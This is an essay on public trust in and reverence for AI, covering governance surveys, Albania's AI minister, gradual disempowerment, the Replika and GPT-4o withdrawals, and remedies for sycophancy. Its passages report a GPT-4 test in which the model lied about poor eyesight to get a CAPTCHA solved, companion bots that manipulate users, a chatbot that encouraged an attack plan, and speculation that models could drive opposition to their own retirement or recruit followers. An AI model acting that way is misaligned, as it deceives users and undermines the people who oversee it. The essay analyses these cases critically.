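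Another answer in the 2021 survey suggests that disgust with politicians mattered more than faith in machines. Only about three in ten Europeans wanted AI rather than a civil servant to decide their own welfare payments, although the question included the claim that AI was often more accurate than humans. Many people were apparently willing to give an algorithm a seat in parliament but not control of their own benefits. Europeans also ranked ending corruption first among the changes that would most improve their belief in democracy.

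The Collective Intelligence Project, which surveys people around the world about AI, asked respondents whether AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. The project's *People are relying on AI for emotional support* reports that 38% agreed, across three surveys of about 1,000 people each between March and August 2025. Agreement rose slightly each time, according to its *A global snapshot of trust and AI*.

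The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI*, a summary of its 2025 surveys, states that 58% of people trust chatbots more than their elected representatives. Slachmuijlder (2025), in *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders*, describes the 58% differently, as the share who trusted their own chatbot to act in their best interests, compared with 28% who trusted elected officials to do so. If she is right, at least 30% trusted the chatbot and not the officials, but the share who trusted the chatbot more could be well below 58%.

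A chatbot also has an easier job than a government, because it has never raised taxes or closed a hospital and rarely has to disappoint one user to help another. Only about 34% of people in the 2025 surveys trusted the companies that make chatbots, and those companies would have considerable influence over any chatbot that governed.

### Thinking it would decide better, and wanting it to decide

In a later Collective Intelligence Project survey of 1,103 people in 69 countries, about 37% again agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than elected representatives. But only 3.7% wanted an AI to make their community's decisions for them, so at least nine in ten of those who thought AI could decide better didn't choose that option. Few people wanted another human to decide for them either (8.4%). Half chose an AI that would help them understand the issues while they decided for themselves.

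Most of the survey's participants also ruled out AI for some decisions even if it made them more accurately than humans: 66% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under, and 71% said it should never set a criminal sentence. Many agreed that humans should decide because humans have to live with the results. The project recruited participants online. They don't represent the world's population, and two-thirds were under 35. Since younger adults were keener on the algorithm in IE University's survey, the public as a whole may be even less willing to hand over decisions.

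People expect even less from the AI their own governments might use. In 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, asked people how confident they were that government agencies using AI in the future would achieve six outcomes. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports that 43% were confident that services would better suit individual needs and 42% that costs would be lower, but only 35% that people would be treated fairly and 34% that agencies would be open about how they used AI. The largest group, 35%, was not confident of any of the six. This group includes some people with no firm opinion, because the OECD counted neutral answers as a lack of confidence.

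The OECD also found that people who trusted their government tended to expect more from its use of AI. This complicates the idea that disgust with politicians drives people towards machines. Someone who thinks politicians are corrupt may like the idea of an incorruptible algorithm, but he has good reason to distrust the one those politicians would buy. We also can't safely assume that people who feel powerless will want a machine in charge, because the evidence for compensatory control is weak.

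Voters have occasionally had the chance to choose a machine. In 2024 Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, promising to let a chatbot make the decisions, and won about 3% of the vote. The same year, Steve Endacott stood for the British parliament as the human representative of "AI Steve" and came last in his constituency with 179 votes. Unknown candidates usually do badly, so these results are only weak evidence that support in polls doesn't turn into votes.

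### Albania's AI minister

Edi Rama, the prime minister of Albania, appealed to the same disgust with corruption in September 2025, when he gave an AI system called Diella the rank of minister and said it would make public tenders free of corruption. Diella started as a chatbot that a state agency built with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción termina envuelta* (Pérez, 2026).

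The law transferred less power than the title of minister implied. The appointment decree put Rama in charge of creating and running the virtual minister, and he said it would take over decisions on tenders step by step. Even if a program ranks every bid, the people who write the criteria and supply the data can still influence who wins. A human minister can at least refuse an improper instruction and resign.

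Diella, a symbol of honest government, was caught up in corruption accusations in its first year. In January 2026, Sula's *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption* called it a smokescreen for embezzlement. By September, the agency that developed it was under investigation over an alleged scheme to rig tenders, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). These are only accusations, and they concern people at the agency, not the software. But they show the weakness in Rama's promise, because Diella depends on people who can take bribes even though the software can't.

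Rama hasn't given up on Diella. On 25 September 2026 he told the United Nations General Assembly that Albania had created it to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, a more modest job than awarding government contracts (speech carried by Zëri, *Rama*, 2026). In *Albania's AI Turn*, Hasanaliaj (2026) asks who is in charge when algorithms shape the state's decisions, and in Diella's case it seems to be Rama.

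### Second opinions

Officials who consult ordinary chatbots may give up more power with less publicity. In August 2025 Ulf Kristersson, then prime minister of Sweden, told the newspaper *Dagens Industri* that he often used ChatGPT and a French rival for a second opinion. Critics objected that nobody had voted for ChatGPT. But prime ministers have always consulted unelected advisers, and Kristersson described using the chatbots only for advice. Outsiders can't tell how often such advice changes an official's mind.

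In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance that stopped the city from charging residents to replace stolen water meters. Ramiro Rosário, the councillor who proposed it, later revealed that ChatGPT had written it. According to the Associated Press, some of the ideas also came from the chatbot, including a 30-day deadline for replacing the meter. The councillors could have rejected the text, but when they voted, the others didn't know that a machine had drafted it.

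### Worry and official resistance

Most people are not eager for machines to govern them. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) reports that across 25 countries, a median of 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% felt both equally. In the United States, 41% expect federal regulation of AI not to go far enough, while 27% expect it to go too far, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). But someone who wants stricter rules for AI companies may still welcome a program that processes their tax refund overnight.

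Governments have also begun to say that humans must stay in charge. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that people must always keep control of AI, in an appeal his office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. He wants Britain to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks.

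This is a political commitment, not yet a law or treaty, and it deals mainly with machines that escape human direction. A minister could honour it and still sign whatever a program recommended, because a human would give final approval each time.

### Losing control without a ruler

Jan Kulveit and co-authors argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose their influence through many small decisions that each look sensible, without any machine seizing power. Suppose a town council has officials check every planning application, which takes three months. A neighbouring town lets a program decide in a minute, and builders start going there. To win them back, the council lets a program make most of its decisions too, and its officials stop reading those files. The officials don't have to admire or praise the program, whereas people living under a leader cult must praise their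 leader.

Kulveit and co-authors apply this reasoning to the economy, culture and the state. These systems serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the systems depend on them. A government that needs its citizens to work, pay taxes and serve as soldiers has to keep them reasonably content, even if it is a dictatorship. If machines did most of the work and produced most of the revenue, this pressure would weaken. Some states funded by oil already depend less on their citizens' consent. Losing influence in one system could also reduce people's influence in the others, since companies that no longer need many workers could use their wealth to shape laws and public opinion.

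*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) supports part of this. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On that definition, people can lose control without any machine gaining it, and AI far weaker than a superintelligence could cause that loss.

The argument explains how machines could end up governing people who tell pollsters that machines never should, but it relies too heavily on competition. Countries keep juries, weekends and safety inspections, although they cost money, because voters want them and the law makes everyone comply. Voters could similarly protect human decisions while they still have the power. AI could also help people understand what their governments are doing, which half the participants in the Collective Intelligence Project's later survey wanted.

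But a law that requires a human decision can be hard to enforce in practice. If the program in Anna's town is right 99 times out of 100, a planning officer who studies every file will fall behind colleagues who just click "approve", and her manager will probably ask her why she is so slow.

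## What harm could reverence for machines do, and what would reduce it?

A planning officer who approves whatever a program recommends does harm only on the occasional file the program gets wrong. She does more harm if she believes it can't be wrong, because then she won't listen to the neighbour who complains. People who merely rely on a machine will usually stop once it has failed often enough, but people who revere it may make excuses for it, as believers did for oracles.

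### Mistakes that nobody challenges

The simplest harm occurs when a machine gives a wrong or dangerous answer and the user acts on it before anyone else hears about it. In experiments such as Shaw and Nave's, people have accepted wrong answers, but they risked nothing worse than getting a puzzle wrong.

A much more serious case occurred on Christmas Day 2021, when Jaswant Singh Chail, who was 19, entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. Chin and colleagues write that a chatbot companion called Sarai urged him on. According to evidence at his sentencing, he believed that Sarai was an angel and that he would join her after death. But he was mentally ill and had apparently formed his plan before he started using the app, so it is hard to say how much difference the chatbot's encouragement made. RAND's cases of delusion raise the same difficulty.

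Relying on a machine can also leave people less able to catch its mistakes later. Chin and colleagues cite three randomised trials by Liu and co-authors, in which people practised with an AI assistant until the researchers took it away without warning. These people then solved 57% of fraction problems, compared with 73% for people who had never had the assistant. Those who lost the assistant also gave up more often. Annoyance at losing it may explain some of the gap, and the trials don't show how long the gap lasts.

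### Owners who steer their followers

McArthur warns that a company could exploit people who think its chatbot is divine. They would hand over personal data without hesitation and buy what the chatbot recommended. The company might also get them to vote for its preferred candidates or intimidate its critics. It would know from their conversations who the worshippers were, which would put them in danger in a country that persecutes religious minorities.

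There is no well-documented case of a company exploiting people's reverence for its chatbot, but companies have exploited users' affection. Freire and colleagues describe an audit of companion apps that found some chatbots answering users' goodbyes with manipulative messages meant to keep them talking. An app called Flourish didn't send such messages, so its competitors' use of them was a choice.

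Steering people's opinions may be harder than keeping them online. In the eight-week experiment on covert persuasion, a chatbot barely changed its users' views. But those users were not particularly devoted to it, and nobody has run the same test on people who are.

### Losing Replika and GPT-4o

The best-documented harm comes from people's resistance when a company changes or withdraws a model. About half the users of Replika, an AI companion app, had a romantic relationship with their companion. In February 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered the app to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that children could access sexual content. Replika's maker, Luka, responded by removing erotic role play for users everywhere without warning, and companions that had flirted the day before now replied, "let's change the subject".

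De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, compared 12,793 Reddit posts from before and after the change. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, partly because people were posting more overall. Positive posts also rose, from 24 a day to 60. But the share of negative posts went up by about 11 percentage points, and it had hardly changed over the same weeks a year earlier. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that posts about mental health rose from 0.13% to 0.65%, which works out at roughly 4 posts before the change and 63 after it. After seven weeks, Luka gave in and let people who had joined before February restore the old version.

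De Freitas and colleagues also asked 120 Replika users how they would feel if various things ceased to exist. The users rated their expected mourning at 64 out of 100 for Replika, 47 for a favourite brand and 75 for a pet. They were probably more attached to Replika than most users, because the researchers recruited them through its own forums. People grieve for pets without deferring to them, so expecting to mourn Replika doesn't show that users would defer to it.

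OpenAI, a much bigger company, faced a similar protest after it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Users campaigned under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company restored the model for paying customers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. One user had named the chatbot Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui". Of the 31 posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed", 16 (52%) also made claims about users' rights, compared with about 15% of the rest. Being given no choice may have led grieving users to make political demands, but 31 posts are too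 few to be sure.

A larger study by Wu (2026), *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, covers 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts up to March 2026. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% its style and the quality of its replies, and 29% users' rights. None of the main categories concerned religion or obedience to the model. Wu used a language model to sort the posts, so the exact shares are uncertain, and people who post under a campaign's hashtag aren't typical users. OpenAI (2026) said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, though the share was higher among the paying customers who could choose it.

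So the campaign looks more like mourning mixed with consumer protest than like worship, but it still matters for safety. OpenAI had withdrawn a flattering update to this model in April 2025, and Wu quotes a member of the company's technical staff calling the model "an insufficiently aligned model", meaning its behaviour didn't match its makers' intentions well enough. Its admirers kept it in ChatGPT for another six months. Nobody has measured whether the delay hurt anyone, but people who love a much more dangerous model could delay its withdrawal in the same way.

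The campaign was still going in October 2026. According to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a supporter asked OpenAI to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He compared this to keeping a finished dish without asking for the recipe. But once people have downloaded a model's weights, its maker can't take them back, even if someone later finds faults in the model. Anthropic took a more cautious approach in November 2025. It promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, which keeps the models from being lost without keeping them in use.

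Attempts to protect users can cause the same grief. 冷杉RECORD's *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* (2026) describes the effects of Chinese rules on humanlike AI that came into force on 15 July 2026. The rules bar companies from pleasing users excessively or leading them into emotional dependence. That day, at least two large platforms removed the humanlike characters that users had built. A restaurant owner in Shandong had just told her AI partner to wait for her to come home when she saw a notice in the app that he had been deleted. Other users complained or sued, and many insisted that they were defending their digital property, not a romance.

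### Could a machine recruit its admirers?

A machine with its own aims would need people for anything it couldn't do itself, such as signing a lease or voting against a law. Devoted users might help without asking why. This is the most alarming of the proposed harms but has the least evidence, since no known model has recruited devoted followers for a plan of its own.

Some parts of the story have happened separately. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 describes a test in which the model told a hired worker that it had poor eyesight, and the worker solved a puzzle for it that was meant to keep bots off websites. The testers had given the model the task, and the worker wasn't devoted to the model. The spiralists whom Lopez described did spread their chatbots' messages out of devotion, but that doesn't show that the chatbots had a plan.

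*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. If companies keep the models that people fight for and retire the others, the models that attract devotion will last longer, even if the models don't want anything. In 1863, Butler described machines evolving this way, with people doing the selecting.

### Letting the machine choose the goals

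People who stopped choosing their own goals would lose control, as Chin and colleagues define it, even if machines gave them everything they needed.

Chin and colleagues think deference to AI could do harm in companies first. AI that plans a company's strategy may favour goals that are easy to measure, such as revenue or market share. If managers keep adopting its suggestions, the company's stated goals can drift away from what its people value, even if no single decision is clearly wrong. Chin and colleagues also worry about ideologies that would hand humanity's future to machines, and they mention Way of the Future, a church that never had enough influence to do this. The users who asked Claude for permission to sleep are a better example of people handing control to a machine, though a very rare one.

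The recommended defence is to let AI help with small goals whose results people can soon check, and to limit it to advice on large ones. Individuals could write down their aims before using AI heavily and review them occasionally. For humanity as a whole, Chin and colleagues recommend going slowly, and suggest that the slowness of international bodies may be an advantage. This advice is sensible but untested, and people who decide slowly can still choose a bad goal.

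### McArthur's case for tolerance

McArthur acknowledges that AI religions carry risks but thinks society should welcome them as a source of meaning and protect them by law. The United States already has more than 2,500 religions, some of which outsiders find bizarre. Its tax authority decides whether to exempt a church by asking whether the members sincerely hold their beliefs and whether their practices are legal. McArthur would apply the same test to people who worship an AI.

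He also argues on practical grounds that a ban would probably fail and that persecution would give the most extreme believers more influence, while tolerance would let outsiders keep talking to the moderate ones. He would still press companies to block openly dangerous doctrines and protect believers' privacy, and he supports teaching the public how AI works.

This argument is persuasive about the believers, but protecting them doesn't require protecting the machine. A person's right to worship a model gives her no obvious right to make a company keep running it. The question is harder if the US government orders the shutdown, because a believer could argue in court that the order burdened her religion, and the government might have to show a compelling reason for it. Serious danger from the model should qualify, but the case could take time.

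McArthur wants people to be optimistic until there is evidence that AI religions do more harm than existing ones. There is little evidence either way, because so few people have practised an AI religion.

### Making people answer first

One remedy for over-reliance is to make people think before they see the machine's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Barbara Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this with 199 people who had to make meals healthier by replacing an ingredient. Some had to choose before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These people followed wrong suggestions less often than people who immediately saw a suggestion and an explanation. But they least liked the designs that protected them best, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy hard thinking.

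*Who Goes First?* (2022), by Riccardo Fogliato and co-authors, found a further drawback to having people answer before they see the AI's advice. In the study, 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI help. Those who recorded a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Committing to an answer apparently made them more stubborn. That would lead them to reject more of the AI's correct advice as well as more of its mistakes, which helps overall only if the AI is wrong fairly often.

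### Doubt and education

Chatbots could also tell people when an answer is doubtful. Sunnie Kim and co-authors tested this in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), in which 404 people, most of them helped by an AI search engine, answered medical questions. When the search engine's answers began with phrases like the one in the title, people agreed with it less and got more questions right, though they still followed some wrong answers. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect.

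Freire and colleagues caution that the confidence a model expresses in words isn't a calibrated estimate. If a chatbot added "I'm not sure" to everything, people would soon learn to ignore it, and a chatbot that sounded sure of its mistakes would make matters worse.

Education has a mixed record of reducing reverence for AI. People who know less about AI tend to find it more magical, which suggests teaching could help. But Freire and colleagues describe week-long workshops in which students learned to program conversational software. Afterwards, the students thought Amazon's assistant Alexa was more intelligent and felt closer to it, and they didn't see it as significantly less human. Perhaps building something makes people fond of it, in which case lessons may need to address that fondness as well as explain the software.

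### The trouble with approval

Developers can train models to flatter less. In *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2023), Jerry Wei and co-authors at Google gave models extra training on examples in which a user's opinion had no bearing on whether a statement was true. The models then repeated users' opinions less often on new questions. Deciding what a chatbot should tell someone about her marriage is harder, because there is no set of correct answers to check against.

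The main obstacle to reducing the harm is that people like flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and co-authors ran two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Flattering answers made people more certain that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. But people rated these answers as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more eager to use it again. Claude's users also gave above-average ratings to conversations that risked distorting their judgement.

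A company that trains its model on users' approval will therefore reward some of the behaviour it wants to prevent. If Anna gives a thumbs-up to an answer that later ruins her marriage, the training data will include only the thumbs-up. The company could ask experts to rate answers, or ask users again months later, but both cost more than counting clicks. If its chatbot also becomes more honest and less pleasant, some users will leave for a competitor's chatbot that agrees with them.

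GPT-4o's return was an example of this pressure. OpenAI said that the users who wanted it back preferred its warmth, and that their feedback directly shaped the next two models. It also gave people controls for how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT sounds. A good doctor can be warm without flattering a patient, even when giving bad news. But a company that measures only whether people enjoyed a conversation can't easily tell warmth from flattery.

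### Making machines seem less like people

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argued in an August 2025 essay that companies should build useful AI that avoids signs of an inner life, such as claims to have feelings. He predicted that "seemingly conscious AI" could arrive within two or three years, and that many people would then believe it was conscious and campaign for its rights.

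Small changes to a chatbot's wording may not achieve much. Freire and colleagues report an experiment in which a system that called itself "I" seemed no more human overall than one that called itself "the system". They also discuss the philosopher Jonathan Birch's ideas for breaking the illusion. A chatbot could occasionally break character, or it could regularly ask users to adjust its personality, to remind them that somebody designed it. New York requires companion apps to remind people every three hours of continuing use that they aren't talking to a human, though most users already know that, as Weizenbaum's secretary did.

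Making machines less humanlike is more likely to reduce attachment than deference. In Colombatto and co-authors' experiment, attributing feelings to a model didn't make people follow its advice more. Fewer people might grieve when an impersonal machine is withdrawn, but people could still treat everything it told them as final.

### What the companies' rules say

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules for how their models should treat users' judgement. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude tells the model to encourage independent thinking, to be wary of promoting its own views and not to flatter. One reason it gives is that a model talking to millions of people could make their opinions more alike. It allows reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, such as asking for working code without wanting to learn programming. By that standard, Anna can let Claude do the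 multiplication for her son's dose, but she probably wouldn't want it to decide the future of her marriage.

OpenAI's Model Spec, as revised in 2025, instructs the company's models not to flatter users, steer them towards an agenda of the model's own or encourage emotional reliance. It also instructs the models to support users' ties with the wider world.

Microsoft's draft code of conduct focuses more on control. It requires models to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules, according to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, a September 2026 report in THE Journal. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

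A published rule gives outsiders a standard to judge a company by. But it doesn't show how the model behaves after a hundred messages from someone who calls it "Master", and in the December 2025 conversations Claude sometimes accepted such titles. Companies also decide how to train on their rules and can rewrite them.

### If the machine really does know better

Many of these remedies assume that people can catch the machine's mistakes if they pay attention. That becomes less realistic as machines improve.

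| Remedy | Would it still help with a machine that is nearly always right? |
|---|---|
| Answering first | It would keep people in practice, but they would lose accuracy if they stuck to their own answers |
| Showing uncertainty | Yes, if the machine can tell which of its answers are doubtful |
| Teaching how AI works | It could warn people about flattery and the owner's interests, but would rarely help them find an error |
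| Training against flattery | Yes, because flattery wastes what the machine knows |
| Less humanlike design | It could reduce attachment, but probably not deference |
| Keeping the power to withdraw a model | Yes, because a capable machine can still have bad aims or a dishonest owner |

People could catch many more of a machine's errors if it honestly marked the answers it was unsure of. Suppose a machine answers 1,000 questions and gets 10 wrong, and a person has time to check 50 answers. If she picks them at random, they will include half an error on average. If the machine marks 50 answers as doubtful and 8 of the 10 errors are among them, she has a chance to find 8. She would still have to recognise the errors, perhaps with the help of an experiment or a separate program. And a dishonest machine could leave the answers that mattered most unmarked.

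Answering a question before asking a machine would still make sense when the question is about what a person wants. A machine might predict how Anna would feel after a divorce better than she could, but she could refuse to let it decide how much her promise should count. If she writes down what she wants from her marriage before she consults the chatbot, she can see later whether her wishes have changed. She may not be able to tell whether the chatbot helped her understand them better or talked her out of them.
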